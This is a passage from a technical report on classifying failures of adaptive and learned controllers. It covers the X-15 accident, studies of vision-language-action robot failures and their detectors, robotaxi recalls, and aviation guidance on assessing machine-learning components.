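| Projection | k may not exceed 20 | k reaches 20 after about four minutes and stays there | an error of 0.05 remains, and the bound must suit the real actuators |

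Leakage can remedy one kind of burst but cause another. If the push disappears, the error dies out and no longer keeps the gain k up, so leakage lowers it. After about four minutes k drops below 1 and the plant is unstable again. Even the smallest disturbance then grows until the error is large enough to raise k.

Projection has the opposite problem. A bound of 20 is safe with lags of 0.05 seconds, but if worn actuators double the lag, the stability limit falls to 16 and the bound still permits values that make the system unstable.

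The designer has to choose a number in advance for each remedy, even though adaptation was meant to work without such knowledge. Engineers can combine the remedies, but they have to give up some accuracy for stability. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) describes how "sobering lessons" about this trade-off turned the field towards adaptive controllers with stability guarantees. Engineers usually freeze the parameters of learned policies at release, which is the extreme form of projection. This prevents drift but also stops the controller from adapting to changes in the plant.

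### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force used to explore flight at more than five times the speed of sound. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* explains that only the third aircraft had an adaptive flight control system, Honeywell's MH-96. The system raised its gain until it detected a slight, rapid oscillation in the control loop, then reduced it. This kept the gain high in thin air, where the control surfaces have little effect, and was supposed to lower it in thick air.

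On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew an X-15 to the edge of space. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment affected the aircraft's guidance and control systems. The aircraft's heading drifted without Adams noticing, and it went out of control at 230,000 feet (about 70 km) and nearly Mach 5. As it fell into thicker air, the adaptive control system set off a pitching oscillation (The Aviationist, *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5*, 2017). The oscillation grew until aerodynamic forces broke the aircraft apart, killing Adams. By the usual account, the system kept driving the oscillation because its gain had stayed too high for the denser air.

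Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board investigating the X-15 accident found that technical and aerodynamic problems had added to the pilot's workload and that vertigo had contributed. The board recommended a heading indicator in the control room and medical screening of future X-15 pilots for vertigo, neither of which would have changed the control system. According to NASA's later account, the electrical anomaly started the accident and the adaptive system contributed to it.

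The details of the accident took much longer to work out. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced it with a full simulation of the aircraft's motion and a detailed model of the MH-96. Decades after the crash, NASA engineers proposed another review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, to resolve "lingering questions" about how the aircraft's systems had failed.

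In this accident, as in the example of the drifting gain, the gain was wrong for the plant and the adaptation did not correct it, but the gain had not risen slowly during a long calm. The aircraft was tumbling into air whose density changed rapidly, with a disoriented pilot and an electrical disturbance, and a fixed control law might not have saved it either. The control system had worked well on earlier flights.

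NASA's review describes the X-15 flight as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive control system. Very few crewed vehicles have had such a system, so this record is weak evidence of safety. The adaptive controller NASA later chose for the Space Launch System, its heavy Moon rocket, borrows concepts from the X-15's.

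## Failures recorded in learned robot and driving controllers

The cause of a learned controller's failure is often hard to establish, but an observer can usually see what the robot did wrong. Since late 2025, several research groups have watched robots run by vision-language-action models and sorted the failures they saw. Each group devised its own categories. The robots, some of them simulated, mostly did short tabletop tasks, such as stacking two cubes or putting a pen in a holder.

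### Missed grasps

The most common failure in several of these studies is a missed grasp. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, tested four learned policies on a two-armed robot that had to wipe a dish, put a sponge in a pot, unzip a bag and fold a pair of shorts. Three were vision-language-action models. The fourth, ACT, imitates demonstrations of a single task and takes no instructions. Each policy had 50 trials per task with the objects in familiar positions, 50 with the objects moved, and 50 with unfamiliar objects in new positions. The best policy, Physical Intelligence's π0, succeeded in 72% of trials with the objects in familiar positions and 59% with unfamiliar objects in new positions. The other three succeeded in only about 6% of trials with unfamiliar objects.

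To classify a failure, Zhang and colleagues replayed the logs and videos and looked for the earliest error that led to it. If the gripper closed off-centre and the arm then drifted, they labelled the failure as a grasp error. They give this distribution for 180 failures, some of them from an additional test in simulation:

| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| Grasp error | 32% |
| Release or placement error | 18% |
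| Drift from the intended path | 15% |
| Action that does not match the instruction | 10% |
| Misjudged position or depth | 9% |
| Planning and execution out of step | 6% |
| Misinterpreted language | 6% |

An eighth category, breakdown under unfamiliar conditions, has no figure of its own, but the others leave 4% for it.

The first four categories are failure modes in this report's sense, and the rest are causes. One failure can fit both a mode and a cause. In one trial, a robot told to put the sponge in the pot began to clean the dish instead. Its action did not match the instruction, but the failure could also be classified as misinterpreted language. Since each failure has only one label, some missed grasps may be counted as misjudged positions.

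The sample is also small. Zhang and colleagues say they reviewed all unsuccessful trials, but their success rates imply about 1,750 failures on the real robot alone, roughly ten times the number in the distribution. Some of the rates, such as 87%, are impossible with exactly 50 trials.

Failed grasps made up an even larger share of the failures in *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly sampled 150 failed runs of π0.5, the successor to π0, from failures they had collected mostly in simulation. A vision-language model drafted the labels, and people reviewed and corrected them.

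| Failure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp failed | 267 | 63.0% |
| No action attempted | 96 | 22.6% |
| Wrong object | 22 | 5.2% |
| Released too early | 16 | 3.8% |
| Reached slightly off target | 12 | 2.8% |
| Put the object down off target | 8 | 1.9% |
| Unstable stack | 2 | 0.5% |
| Lost the object on the way | 1 | 0.2% |

Zheng and colleagues describe these 424 failures in their text as video segments, each showing one attempt, from 150 episodes, but label them failed episodes in their table, so it is unclear which they are. If they are segments, a robot that missed a cube three times in one run contributes three failed grasps, and "no action attempted" accounts for 22.6% of attempts, which may differ from its share of runs. They also write "this task" in the singular, so the sample may come from only one task.

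Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, used a cheap robot arm whose joints have some play and whose movements are imprecise. It had to move a pen, sort coloured blocks, pack snacks into a box and put a pen in a holder. They ran four policies 20 times on each task, or 320 trials in all. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 56% of its trials, and the worst, SmolVLA, in 33%. Adding up their counts for all four policies gives 181 failures with these labels:

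| Label | Meaning | Failures with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp instability | the gripper fails to take or keep hold of the object | 171 (94%) |
| Repetition loop | the robot repeats movements without progress | 171 (94%) |
| State mismatch | the robot carries on as if an earlier step had worked | 130 (72%) |
| Precision misalignment | the robot misses a tight position, such as the pen holder | 17 (9%) |

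Yu and Qiu write that each failed trial got one label for its dominant cause, but their counts average 2.7 labels per failure. The table therefore shows how often each problem appeared but gives little information about which came first. The 94% for grasping is not comparable with the 32% or 63% in the other two studies, where each failure counted only once.

### Right movement, wrong task

A robot can also move smoothly and accurately but do something other than what it was instructed to do. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) calls this semantic misalignment and distinguishes it from control errors such as dropping an object. In one example, the robot is told to rotate a pink cube to the left but rotates it to the right. The CoinRun policy that ran past the coin was similarly competent at a behavior that wasn't the intended one.

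Yu and Qiu similarly separate semantic failures from execution failures. They count state mismatch as semantic and take the average of grasp instability and repetition loops as the execution rate. For π0.5's failures, this gives an execution rate of 91% and a semantic rate of 46%. But their example of state mismatch is a robot that tries to carry an object it has failed to grasp. That robot may have interpreted the instruction correctly but failed to detect that its gripper was empty.

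In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) trained two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 40 simulated tasks and tested them on 90 others, which had 74 different instructions. OpenVLA-OFT failed at least once on 73 of the instructions and π0.5 on 60. One annotator gave each of these 133 combinations of instruction and model a single label, and the most common label was misunderstanding.

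| Mode | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | asked for the middle bowl of a row, the robot takes the one in the middle of the camera image | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | asked for the milk, it takes a can | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | it reaches for the right object but not far enough down | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | it completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

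The two models' failure distributions are very similar, which Kwon and colleagues take as a sign that the taxonomy is stable across designs. This is limited evidence, because both models learned from the same 40 tasks and the same person labelled both sets of failures.

The boundary between the first two categories depends on the wording of the instruction. If a robot takes the wrong bowl, the failure is a misunderstanding when the bowl was described as "the middle bowl" and a perception failure when it was named directly, even if the robot moves identically in both cases.

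Differences in the tests probably explain much of the contrast with the grasping studies. Kwon and colleagues kept the scenes familiar but changed the instructions, so the models often misinterpreted them. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the objects and their positions changed, and the robots often missed the objects. Kwon's group also counted each failed instruction once per model, however many runs failed. None of these percentages can be used as a general failure rate for learned robot policies.

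### Active, passive and reactive

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) describe three failure modes that come close to active, passive and reactive, though these groups do not use those categories. They ran three policies 500 times each on ten simulated tasks and recorded 517 failures. In the first mode, which they call stagnation, the gripper settled in one position and the commands shrank to almost zero. In the second, the arm made large movements without advancing the task. In the third, the robot repeated an action that did not work, such as a missed grasp. They give no counts for each mode, but report that OpenVLA often stagnated, π0-FAST more often made large movements without progress, and π0 commonly repeated failed grasps.

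The table places the observed modes in the older classes. The placement is an interpretation, based on what the robot does in a video.

| Observed mode | Active or passive | Reactive, meaning that it depends on the inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| No action, stagnation | passive | possibly, if the robot would start with the object elsewhere |
| Large ineffective motion | active | unclear without further tests |
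| Repeated failed grasp | the arm is active, but the object stays put | probably, since the same view leads to the same miss |
| Grasp or placement slightly off | active, similar to an offset | usually |
| Released too early | active | usually |
| Wrong object | active | yes, it depends on the image and the instruction |
| Second step abandoned | passive after the first step | probably |

The repeated grasp is the hardest case to classify because the answer depends on what counts as the plant. If the plant is the arm, the failure is active, because wrong commands keep moving it. If the plant is the cup that the arm should lift, the result is the same as with no command at all. A monitor that only checks whether the motors are receiving commands would not detect the failure.

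Most of these failures belong to the reactive class, because a vision-language-action model computes its commands from images and an instruction. A video of one failure cannot show which input mattered, but engineers can find out by changing one input at a time. Kwon and colleagues did something similar by moving the base of a real robot arm. With a familiar object, the policy still succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 trials when the object was within the range of positions used in training, but in at most 2 of 10 when it was outside that range. The missed grasps therefore depended strongly on position. In simulation, Zheng and colleagues found that π0.5 stacked two cubes in 71% of runs on a clear table and 16% on a cluttered one.

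The mapping helps mainly with choosing a monitor. A timer can detect a robot that has stopped, and a limit on speed or reach can detect one that swings its arm too far. Neither works well for a robot that keeps repeating a failed grasp, since it is still moving within normal limits. Detecting that failure requires counting the attempts or measuring progress, such as whether the cup has left the table. The right response also depends on the failure, since stopping the arm makes sense if it is swinging about but changes nothing if it has already stopped.

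Two annotators could still classify the same video differently. Suppose a robot closes its gripper beside a cup three times, moves its empty gripper to the shelf as if it held the cup, and then stops. The five schemes would probably label it like this:

| Scheme | Probable label |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | grasp error, because it came first |
| Zheng and colleagues | grasp failed, or, if each attempt counts, three failed grasps and perhaps one "no action attempted" |
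| Yu and Qiu | grasp instability, repetition loop and state mismatch |
| Ma and colleagues | repeated ineffective actions, followed by stagnation |
| Kwon and colleagues | execution misalignment |

An annotator using the older classes would call the failure active until the robot stops and passive afterwards, and would have to decide how long a pause must last to count as stopping. A second grasp is also ambiguous, because it is a sensible retry if it works and the start of a repetition loop if it does not. In Yu and Qiu's packing task, π0.5 succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, and in six of those 11 successes it had recovered from an earlier failure. A monitor that stopped the robot after its first missed grasp could have turned some of those six into failures.

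Zhang and colleagues refined their categories by cross-checking among annotators, but they do not report how often the annotators agreed. They also admit that many scenes are hard to attribute to a single root cause. Kwon and colleagues had only one annotator, so they could not measure agreement. Zheng and colleagues had a model draft labels, which could introduce another bias, because a reviewer may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves.

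### Detecting the failures

Ma and colleagues looked for signs of failure in the commands. At each planning step, π0 produces a plan of 50 commands. It executes the first five and then makes a new plan, so successive plans overlap. Two measurements capture much of what goes wrong:

c = (1/M) Σ ‖a′ₖ₊ⱼ − aⱼ‖

r = (1/H) Σ ‖aⱼ‖

a′ is the old plan, a is the new plan, k is the number of commands already executed, M is the number of overlapping commands compared, and H is the plan length. A large c means the new plan differs greatly from the old one where they overlap, and a large r means the planned movements are large.

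The method adds up c, r, a version of r for the executed commands, and recent averages of all three. A higher total counts as stronger evidence of failure. This should work for a robot that swings its arm about. But the total could be low for two other failures, because r is small when a robot has stopped and c is small when it keeps repeating the same grasp.

The results partly support this. The table gives the probability that a detector ranks a random failing moment above a random normal one, so guessing would score 50%. The figures are for the simpler of two detector designs, on tasks it had not trained on.

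| Policy | Typical failure | Trained on the command score alone | After training on human labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | large swings | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| OpenVLA | stagnation | 61.3% | 63.0% |
| π0 | repeated grasps | 30.7% | 90.5% |

For π0, the command score was worse than guessing, as expected if its repeated grasps produced unusually low scores. OpenVLA fits this explanation less well, because its stagnation should also have produced low scores. Ma and colleagues do not link the scores to the failure modes in this way, and the policies differ in other ways. For instance, OpenVLA produces only one command at a time, so it has no overlapping plans to compare.

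The human labels mark when each failure began. They made a large difference for π0 even though they covered only 15% of the runs on three of the ten tasks. At the most accurate setting, the alarm came on average slightly before the marked start of the failure, which could leave time to intervene, though nobody tested whether an intervention would have worked.

A controller's commands alone are little help in judging whether a smooth movement matches the instruction. Grislain and colleagues trained a vision-language model to check this from images. They created examples of failure by pairing recordings of successful movements with the wrong instruction. The model was right in 90% of cases in simulation and 74% on real-world recordings after some further training. Guessing would be right about half the time.

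Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, built a detector that treats planning and execution separately. In a planning failure, the robot's list of steps is wrong, for example because it leaves out opening a drawer. In an execution failure, the robot carries out a step badly. They tested several detectors on recordings of a real arm, half of them successes:

| Detector | Execution | Planning |
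|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 77% | 89% |
| GPT-4o, a general model | 77% | 85% |
| I-FailSense, as released | 47% | 46% |
| I-FailSense, retrained on Guardian's data | 55% | 60% |

I-FailSense did no better than chance on the new robot, so the accuracy that Grislain and colleagues report may not hold for other set-ups. Pacaud and colleagues had an interest in showing that their detector was better, but it did not beat GPT-4o on execution failures here. The planning results are less realistic than the execution results because the researchers created the planning failures by altering correct plans. Their robot had a separate planner, whereas many vision-language-action models turn images directly into commands, with no written plan to check.

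### Correcting the failures

Kwon and colleagues designed their taxonomy around which failures an observer could correct with one sentence. They identified one such type, execution misalignment, in which the robot has the right object and the right plan but moves too far, too little or too weakly. An observer might write "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into a direction, a size and a time window, and the controller adds a small downward push to the policy's commands during that second without changing the policy itself.

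On the real arm with the moved base, such corrections raised the number of successes from 10 to 30 out of 30 trials in each of two tests with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new object. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials with and without a correction, because the robot never got past the first step. These results are the best evidence that one of these categories predicts what will fix a failure, although the researchers wrote the corrections themselves.

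Corrections can also do harm. If p is the share of runs that fail without a correction, ρ the share of those that the correction rescues, and β the share of successful runs that it spoils, the success rate changes by

pρ − (1 − p)β.

In a simulated task with a mug and a microwave, π0.5 failed in 9 of 50 runs. Applying a fixed correction fixed 5 of these failures but made 8 of the 41 successful runs fail, so the success rate fell by 6 percentage points. A fixed correction only works if the robot makes nearly the same mistake every time or, in the older vocabulary, if the failure is systematic and behaves like a constant offset.

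When GPT-5 mini, a small language model, wrote the corrections from the same videos, they fixed none of the failures in up to ten attempts. Kwon and colleagues doubt that a stronger model alone would close the gap. They cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot. It often seemed to understand the task but got lift heights, approach angles or the timing of corrections wrong.

Failures can sometimes be reduced without classifying them first. Zheng and colleagues trained one part of their policy on successful runs and another on failed runs, without labeling the failures by type. During use, the policy steers away from what the second part would do, most strongly where the two parts differ. On a real robot arm picking up a yellow cube, this raised the success rate from 50% to 92% over 50 trials. They sorted the failures into types afterwards, but only to describe them.

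### Two failures on the road

In driving, the public record consists largely of recalls and investigations, which seldom identify the part that failed. In 2025, the robotaxi company Zoox recalled 258 vehicles because their automated driving system could brake hard unexpectedly. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had been investigating since 2024, after two motorcyclists ran into the backs of Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly. Stopping was not a safe response for the motorcyclists behind. The braking was an active failure, and a commission if nothing on the road called for it.

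The other case involves a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta that came upon a school bus that had stopped to let children off, with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then pulled out around the front of the bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles that December to correct the software. In terms of unsafe control actions, the car stopped braking too soon. An analyst could also call the failure an omission, because the car did not wait, or a commission, because it drove off when it should have stayed still.

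The public accounts of both cases refer to the driving system or its software and do not attribute the failure to a learned part. Both companies use neural networks, but their cars also contain handwritten rules. The robotaxi in Atlanta could have taken the same path past the bus whether it failed to recognise the stop arm, misjudged what the bus would do, or followed a rule that let it go after a pause.

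## Where learned components do not fit the categories

Even engineers with full access to the Atlanta robotaxi might have had trouble classifying its failure using the older terms. Those terms work best for a controller whose parts have known jobs and limits, and a trained network often has neither. Some of the resulting problems are new, but others also occur with handwritten control laws.

### Failing with nothing broken

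A learned controller can fail even when every part works and every command pushes the plant in the right direction. The policy in an earlier section, trained only on recordings of small deviations, failed this way. Suppose a similar policy controls the same unstable plant, x' = x + u, but this time the plant can survive deviations of up to 5. The policy commands −3x while |x| is at most 1, and beyond that the command's magnitude stays at 3.

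The controller does not recover the plant once |x| exceeds 3. From x = 2.9, the deviation shrinks to 1 in 3.0 seconds and then decays to zero. From x = 3.1, it grows to the limit of 5 in the same time, although a command only 4% stronger would have made it shrink.

This failure is hard to call active or passive, since the controller pushes towards the target the whole time. It is reactive, because it depends on the inputs, and an analyst using guidewords could call it a subtle wrong value. Car engineers would call it a functional insufficiency. Bensalem and colleagues regard hazards like this, which arise without a malfunction, as the crucial gap that engineers must close before they can justify using learned components.

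But if engineers connect the healthy law u = −3x to an ordinary actuator that cannot deliver more than 3, the plant moves exactly as it does under the learned policy. No one could tell the two cases apart from a recording of the motion. Control engineers have long dealt with such actuator limits.

The manufacturer states the actuator's limit, and from that number an engineer can calculate that the plant cannot be recovered beyond |x| = 3 and set a monitor to act well before that. The policy's limit is undocumented, though engineers could find it in this example by feeding in a few hundred values of x and recording the commands. They would have to repeat the search after every retraining, and if the policy took camera images instead of x, they could not test every possible input.

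The claim is true, but not because the components are learned. The landing logic in the Warsaw accident was not learned, and it also worked as its designers intended. For a monitor's designer, whether the controller's limits are known matters more than whether the controller was learned.

### A failure rate that depends on the surroundings

A network with fixed parameters makes systematic mistakes, but engineers usually describe them with an error rate, as they would for a valve that breaks at random. The rate depends on where they use the network, as the earlier example of foggy images showed.

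Suppose 0.1% of a car's encounters are of a rare kind, such as a cyclist carrying a ladder, and the network fails in 1% of these. In all other encounters it fails once in a million. The overall rate is 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about 1.1 failures in 100,000 encounters. In a city where 2% of encounters are of the rare kind, the same network fails about 20 times in 100,000 encounters, which is about 18 times as often.

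Bensalem and colleagues give the general formula. If f(x) is the right answer for input x, N(x) is the network's answer, and O(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, the error rate is

G = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x),

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Nothing in the bracket is random, and all the probability comes from O. They note that G is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. The boiler cutoff with a worn valve and the network that misjudges ladders can therefore have the same figure in a safety calculation.

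A failure rate means something different for a network than for a valve. Worn valves turn up all over a fleet, whereas a network's failures are concentrated in particular places. Suppose a landing network fails on one runway in a hundred. If every runway has the same traffic, 1% of landings fail, but an aircraft that returns to an affected runway every evening fails every evening, and most other aircraft never fail. The usual formulas for redundancy and test intervals would give wrong answers because they only hold if separate units fail independently.

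Aviation bodies have not settled on one view of this. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA asks for a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode of a learned component, based on performance measurements, where a safety assessment needs numbers. One suggested method is to add the generalisation gap, the amount by which the error may be larger on new data, to the error measured during training. If a network errs on 0.8% of its training images and the gap is at most 0.4 percentage points, the estimate is 1.2%. EASA warns that such errors are averages, and acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging.

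*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee's presentation of its draft standard for machine learning in aviation, treats a deployed model as software. It classes the model as either correct or incorrect, and only the hardware that runs it as random. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some errors. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model meets its threshold. If the threshold is one error in 10,000 images, a model that gets one image in 20,000 wrong is correct.

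When engineers discover a mistake in a handwritten control law, such as the law that mishandled strong crosswinds, they usually remove it. Under the idea of "possible perfection", a safety-critical program may even contain no faults at all. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this idea can apply to learned models in real use, because testers find the models' failures too easily. A learned component's error rate therefore stays in the safety assessment as a permanent property, even after engineers know about many of the errors behind it.

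Separate failure rates for separate conditions are more useful than an average. Suppose that about one in 1,000 encounters in one city involves a cyclist carrying a ladder, and that the system fails in about 1% of those. A test of 100,000 random encounters there would include about 100 such cyclists and perhaps one failure among them, too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%. A test of 10,000 encounters with such cyclists would produce about 100 failures. Engineers could then calculate the overall rate for another city from how common these cyclists are there, provided somebody had recognised that they form a separate condition.

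EASA's guidance also divides uncertainty into two types, which correspond poorly to "systematic" and "random" failures. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as a gap in the training data, and more data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or inconsistent labels. If annotators mislabel some training images at random, the network may learn a mistake that every copy repeats every time, which is a systematic failure with a random cause.

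The network's mistakes still have a systematic cause, so adding a spare copy won't help. But engineers can quote a failure rate for them, as they do for random failures, as long as they specify the environment it applies to.

### Several functions in one network

Chernetsov and Laabs sorted failures partly by which function goes wrong: the mode logic, the normal control functions or the protections. A handwritten control law has separate code for each of these, but a single network that turns measurements directly into commands isn't divided this way.

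Suppose a handwritten law for the same plant commands −2x up to |x| = 1, and beyond that a protection mode commands 4 towards the target. At x = 1.2 the law should command −4, but it commands −2.4. An engineer can check the variable in the program that selects the mode. If it still selects normal control, the mode logic has failed. If it selects the protection mode, that mode contains the wrong number.

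Suppose a network has learned to imitate the whole law and also commands −2.4 at x = 1.2. It need not have a variable that selects a mode. It computes one curve, which bends from the normal commands towards the stronger ones, so an engineer could equally well say that it switches too late or that its protection is too weak.

SAE International and EUROCAE describe the same problem in general terms. Engineers can trace conventional source code to functional requirements, but they cannot directly trace a design produced by training to what the function needs. Programmers judge how thorough their tests are by measuring how many of a program's statements the tests have run, and researchers have adapted such measures to neural networks. Bensalem and colleagues object that neurons have no clear meaning, unlike program variables, so the adapted measures may be unrelated to the properties that testers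 care about.

Learned components are also harder to repair. Changing the handwritten protection from 4 to 5 leaves every command below |x| = 1 unchanged, but training the network on more examples near x = 1.2 adjusts parameters that it may also use near x = 0. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) retrained a controller on its own failures. They caution that retraining can introduce new failure modes, so engineers have to repeat the analysis and retraining until the result is good enough.

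Engineers can work around the problem if they define the functions by situation instead of by code, much as Senczyszyn and colleagues divided a drone's mission into phases. "Protection" then means whatever the controller does beyond |x| = 1, and testers can count its failures there. This works for sorting failures but gives little guidance on repairing them.

Engineers can also avoid training one network to do everything. The draft standard defines a machine learning constituent as the learned models together with the data processing they need, and treats it as a single entity for assurance. Engineers can keep the protections outside the constituent, in ordinary code that they can still inspect.

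For a network that performs all the functions, the claim holds, and it has no close counterpart in handwritten control laws. But the argument is based on how networks are built, not on an experiment in which engineers tried and failed to separate the functions. They might one day find something inside a particular network that acts like a mode switch.

### Large errors without harm, small errors with it

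A learned component can make a large error without endangering the plant, and a small error can lead to an accident. Chakraborty and colleagues found both in simulations of a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. A network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ, from images taken by a camera on the right wing. A hand-coded rule set the rate of turn to tan(−0.74p − 0.44θ). On the runway they describe in most detail, a run counted as a failure if the aircraft got 10 m or more from the centreline.

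They wanted to know which starting positions and headings would lead to a failure within ten seconds. For each one, they defined

V = min l(t),

where l is the distance to the edge of the runway, negative once the aircraft has left it, and the minimum covers the whole ten seconds. If the aircraft comes within 2 m of the edge and recovers, V is 2. If it ends up 1 m beyond the edge, V is −1. Every start with V at or below zero is a failure of the system, however good or bad the individual estimates were.

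Simulating a million runs would have taken an estimated 70 days. Instead, the researchers generated images for about a million sampled states, recorded the steering command for each, and trained a second network to satisfy the equation linking V in each state to V in neighbouring states. This took about 15 hours. The resulting map is itself a learned approximation, but it agreed with the results of an earlier conventional calculation.

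They compared this map with a simpler one that marked a state as a failure whenever the first network's estimation error exceeded a threshold. The two maps disagreed. The aircraft stayed on the runway from some states with errors above the threshold, probably because the steering rule corrected its path as better images came in, and ran off from some states with errors below it. Changing the threshold did not make the maps agree.

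For example, suppose the controller for the unstable plant applies u = −3(x + e), where e is the error in an estimate of x, and |x| must again stay below 2. A constant error makes the plant settle at x = −1.5e.

| Error in the estimate | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3, for 0.1 seconds | x = 0 | x reaches −0.82, then returns to 0 |
| 1, permanently | x = 0 | x settles at −1.5 |
| 1.4, permanently | x = 0 | x reaches −2 after 1.5 s |
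| the estimate is always 30% of the true value, so the error is −0.07 at first | x = 0.1 | x grows and reaches 2 after 30 s |

The smallest error makes the system fail because it grows with x and weakens every correction, like the weakened control law in an earlier section. The largest error does the least harm because it soon ends. An average error over many unrelated images doesn't show how long an error lasts or whether it grows with x.

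The surroundings also affected the simulated aircraft in ways that no one could have predicted from the size of an error. In the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off. From the same starting point at night, the marking was too dark to see and the aircraft taxied safely. Elsewhere on the runway, darkness hid the centreline, and the aircraft failed only at night. Cloud made little difference, because the software averages neighbouring pixels before the network receives the image.

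Dependability researchers already distinguish errors from failures. With a conventional sensor, however, engineers can often rely on a stated error bound. In the example, if the manufacturer guarantees that the magnitude of e never exceeds 1.33, the plant stays within its limit whatever pattern the errors follow. Tests of a network seldom provide such a bound, and an average error of 0.1 is compatible with all four rows of the table.

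EASA's suggested procedure deals with part of this. After estimating the learned component's failure probability, the applicant analyses how later processing changes it, and EASA expects that processing usually to reduce it. In the taxiing study, the steering rule kept some large errors from causing runway departures, but it also turned some small ones into departures. EASA's suggestion to choose an error measure that reflects the hazard would help. Bensalem and colleagues recommend analysing the whole system before examining the learned component separately, and the taxiing results support that order.

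A monitor can also learn from system failures. Chakraborty and colleagues trained an image classifier on 240,000 images labelled with the map of V. The images showed three runways in the morning and at night. They tested the classifier on evening images of the same runways and two new ones. They set its alarm threshold to catch at least 99.5% of failure images similar to those in a calibration set. In the tests, it caught 99.2% of failure images on average and classified 89.8% of all images correctly. At San Francisco, one of the new runways, it misclassified more than a quarter of the images, and nearly all of these errors were false alarms.

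When the aircraft slowed down at each alarm, the share of starting states from which it left the runway fell from 25.75% to 14.83%. The classifier did poorly on yellow lines, which caused errors in the taxiing network on one test runway but did not appear on any training runway. The monitor's training data therefore lacked examples of a feature that the controller also handled poorly.

The claim is well supported as a warning against judging a controller by its component's accuracy, although the evidence comes from one simulated aircraft with a simple steering rule. It is a weak objection to the older classes, which already include terms for the difference.

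### Networks that make the same mistakes

Copies of one network all repeat any mistake it learned in training, so engineers might train several networks separately and combine their outputs by voting. This helps only if the networks make their mistakes on different inputs.

Chakraborty and colleagues tried a similar method as an alternative monitor for the taxiing aircraft. They trained five versions of the network from different random starting parameters and raised an alarm when the five estimates differed by more than a threshold. In one region of starting states, the estimates were wrong but close together, so there was no alarm when the aircraft needed one. In another, the estimates differed enough to raise an alarm although the aircraft was safe. The result shows that separately trained networks can share mistakes, but it doesn't establish how often they do. Varying only the starting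 parameters is also a weak way to make networks diverse.

Even a slight tendency for networks to fail on the same images is enough to spoil the benefit of voting. In every case in the table, each of three networks fails on 0.1% of images overall. All the failures occur on a set of hard images, but they are more concentrated in some cases than in others. On any particular hard image, the networks fail independently of one another.

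| Share of images that are hard | Chance that a network fails on a hard image | One network fails | At least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in a million |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 280 in a million |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 in a million |
| 0.125% | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,120 in a million |

In the second row, the correlation between two networks' failures is only about 0.1, yet voting fails about 93 times as often as it would with independent networks. In the last row, voting is slightly worse than using one network, because the majority is usually wrong on the hard images.

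EASA asks applicants who duplicate a function to verify the expected improvement, for example by checking that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. This check needs a lot of data. It is feasible at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, as in the table. In 100,000 test images, two independent networks would both fail on the same image about 0.1 times on average, and two networks from the second row about ten times. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, independent networks would both fail on one image in ten billion, which no realistic test could confirm.

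Separately written programs have the same weakness. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written from one specification and ran them on a million test cases. Programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because some cases were difficult for all the programmers.

Adding a different kind of measurement is more promising than adding another network that uses the same camera. In one test, Chakraborty and colleagues switched to a simulated satellite position whenever the monitor raised an alarm, and kept the same steering rule. Far fewer starting states then led off the runway. However, they simulated the satellite position by adding random noise to the true one, so they assumed that its errors were independent of the camera's. A real installation would have to demonstrate this.

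The claim about copies is certain. For separately trained networks, engineers should measure how independent the failures are before relying on that independence in a calculation.

### Whether the difference is only one of degree

One could object that most of these claims also apply to conventional control systems. The AW609's control law failed without a broken part. Handwritten laws also have failures that depend on their inputs, and separate teams make the same mistakes. If the older classes were good enough for those cases, they may be good enough for learned controllers.

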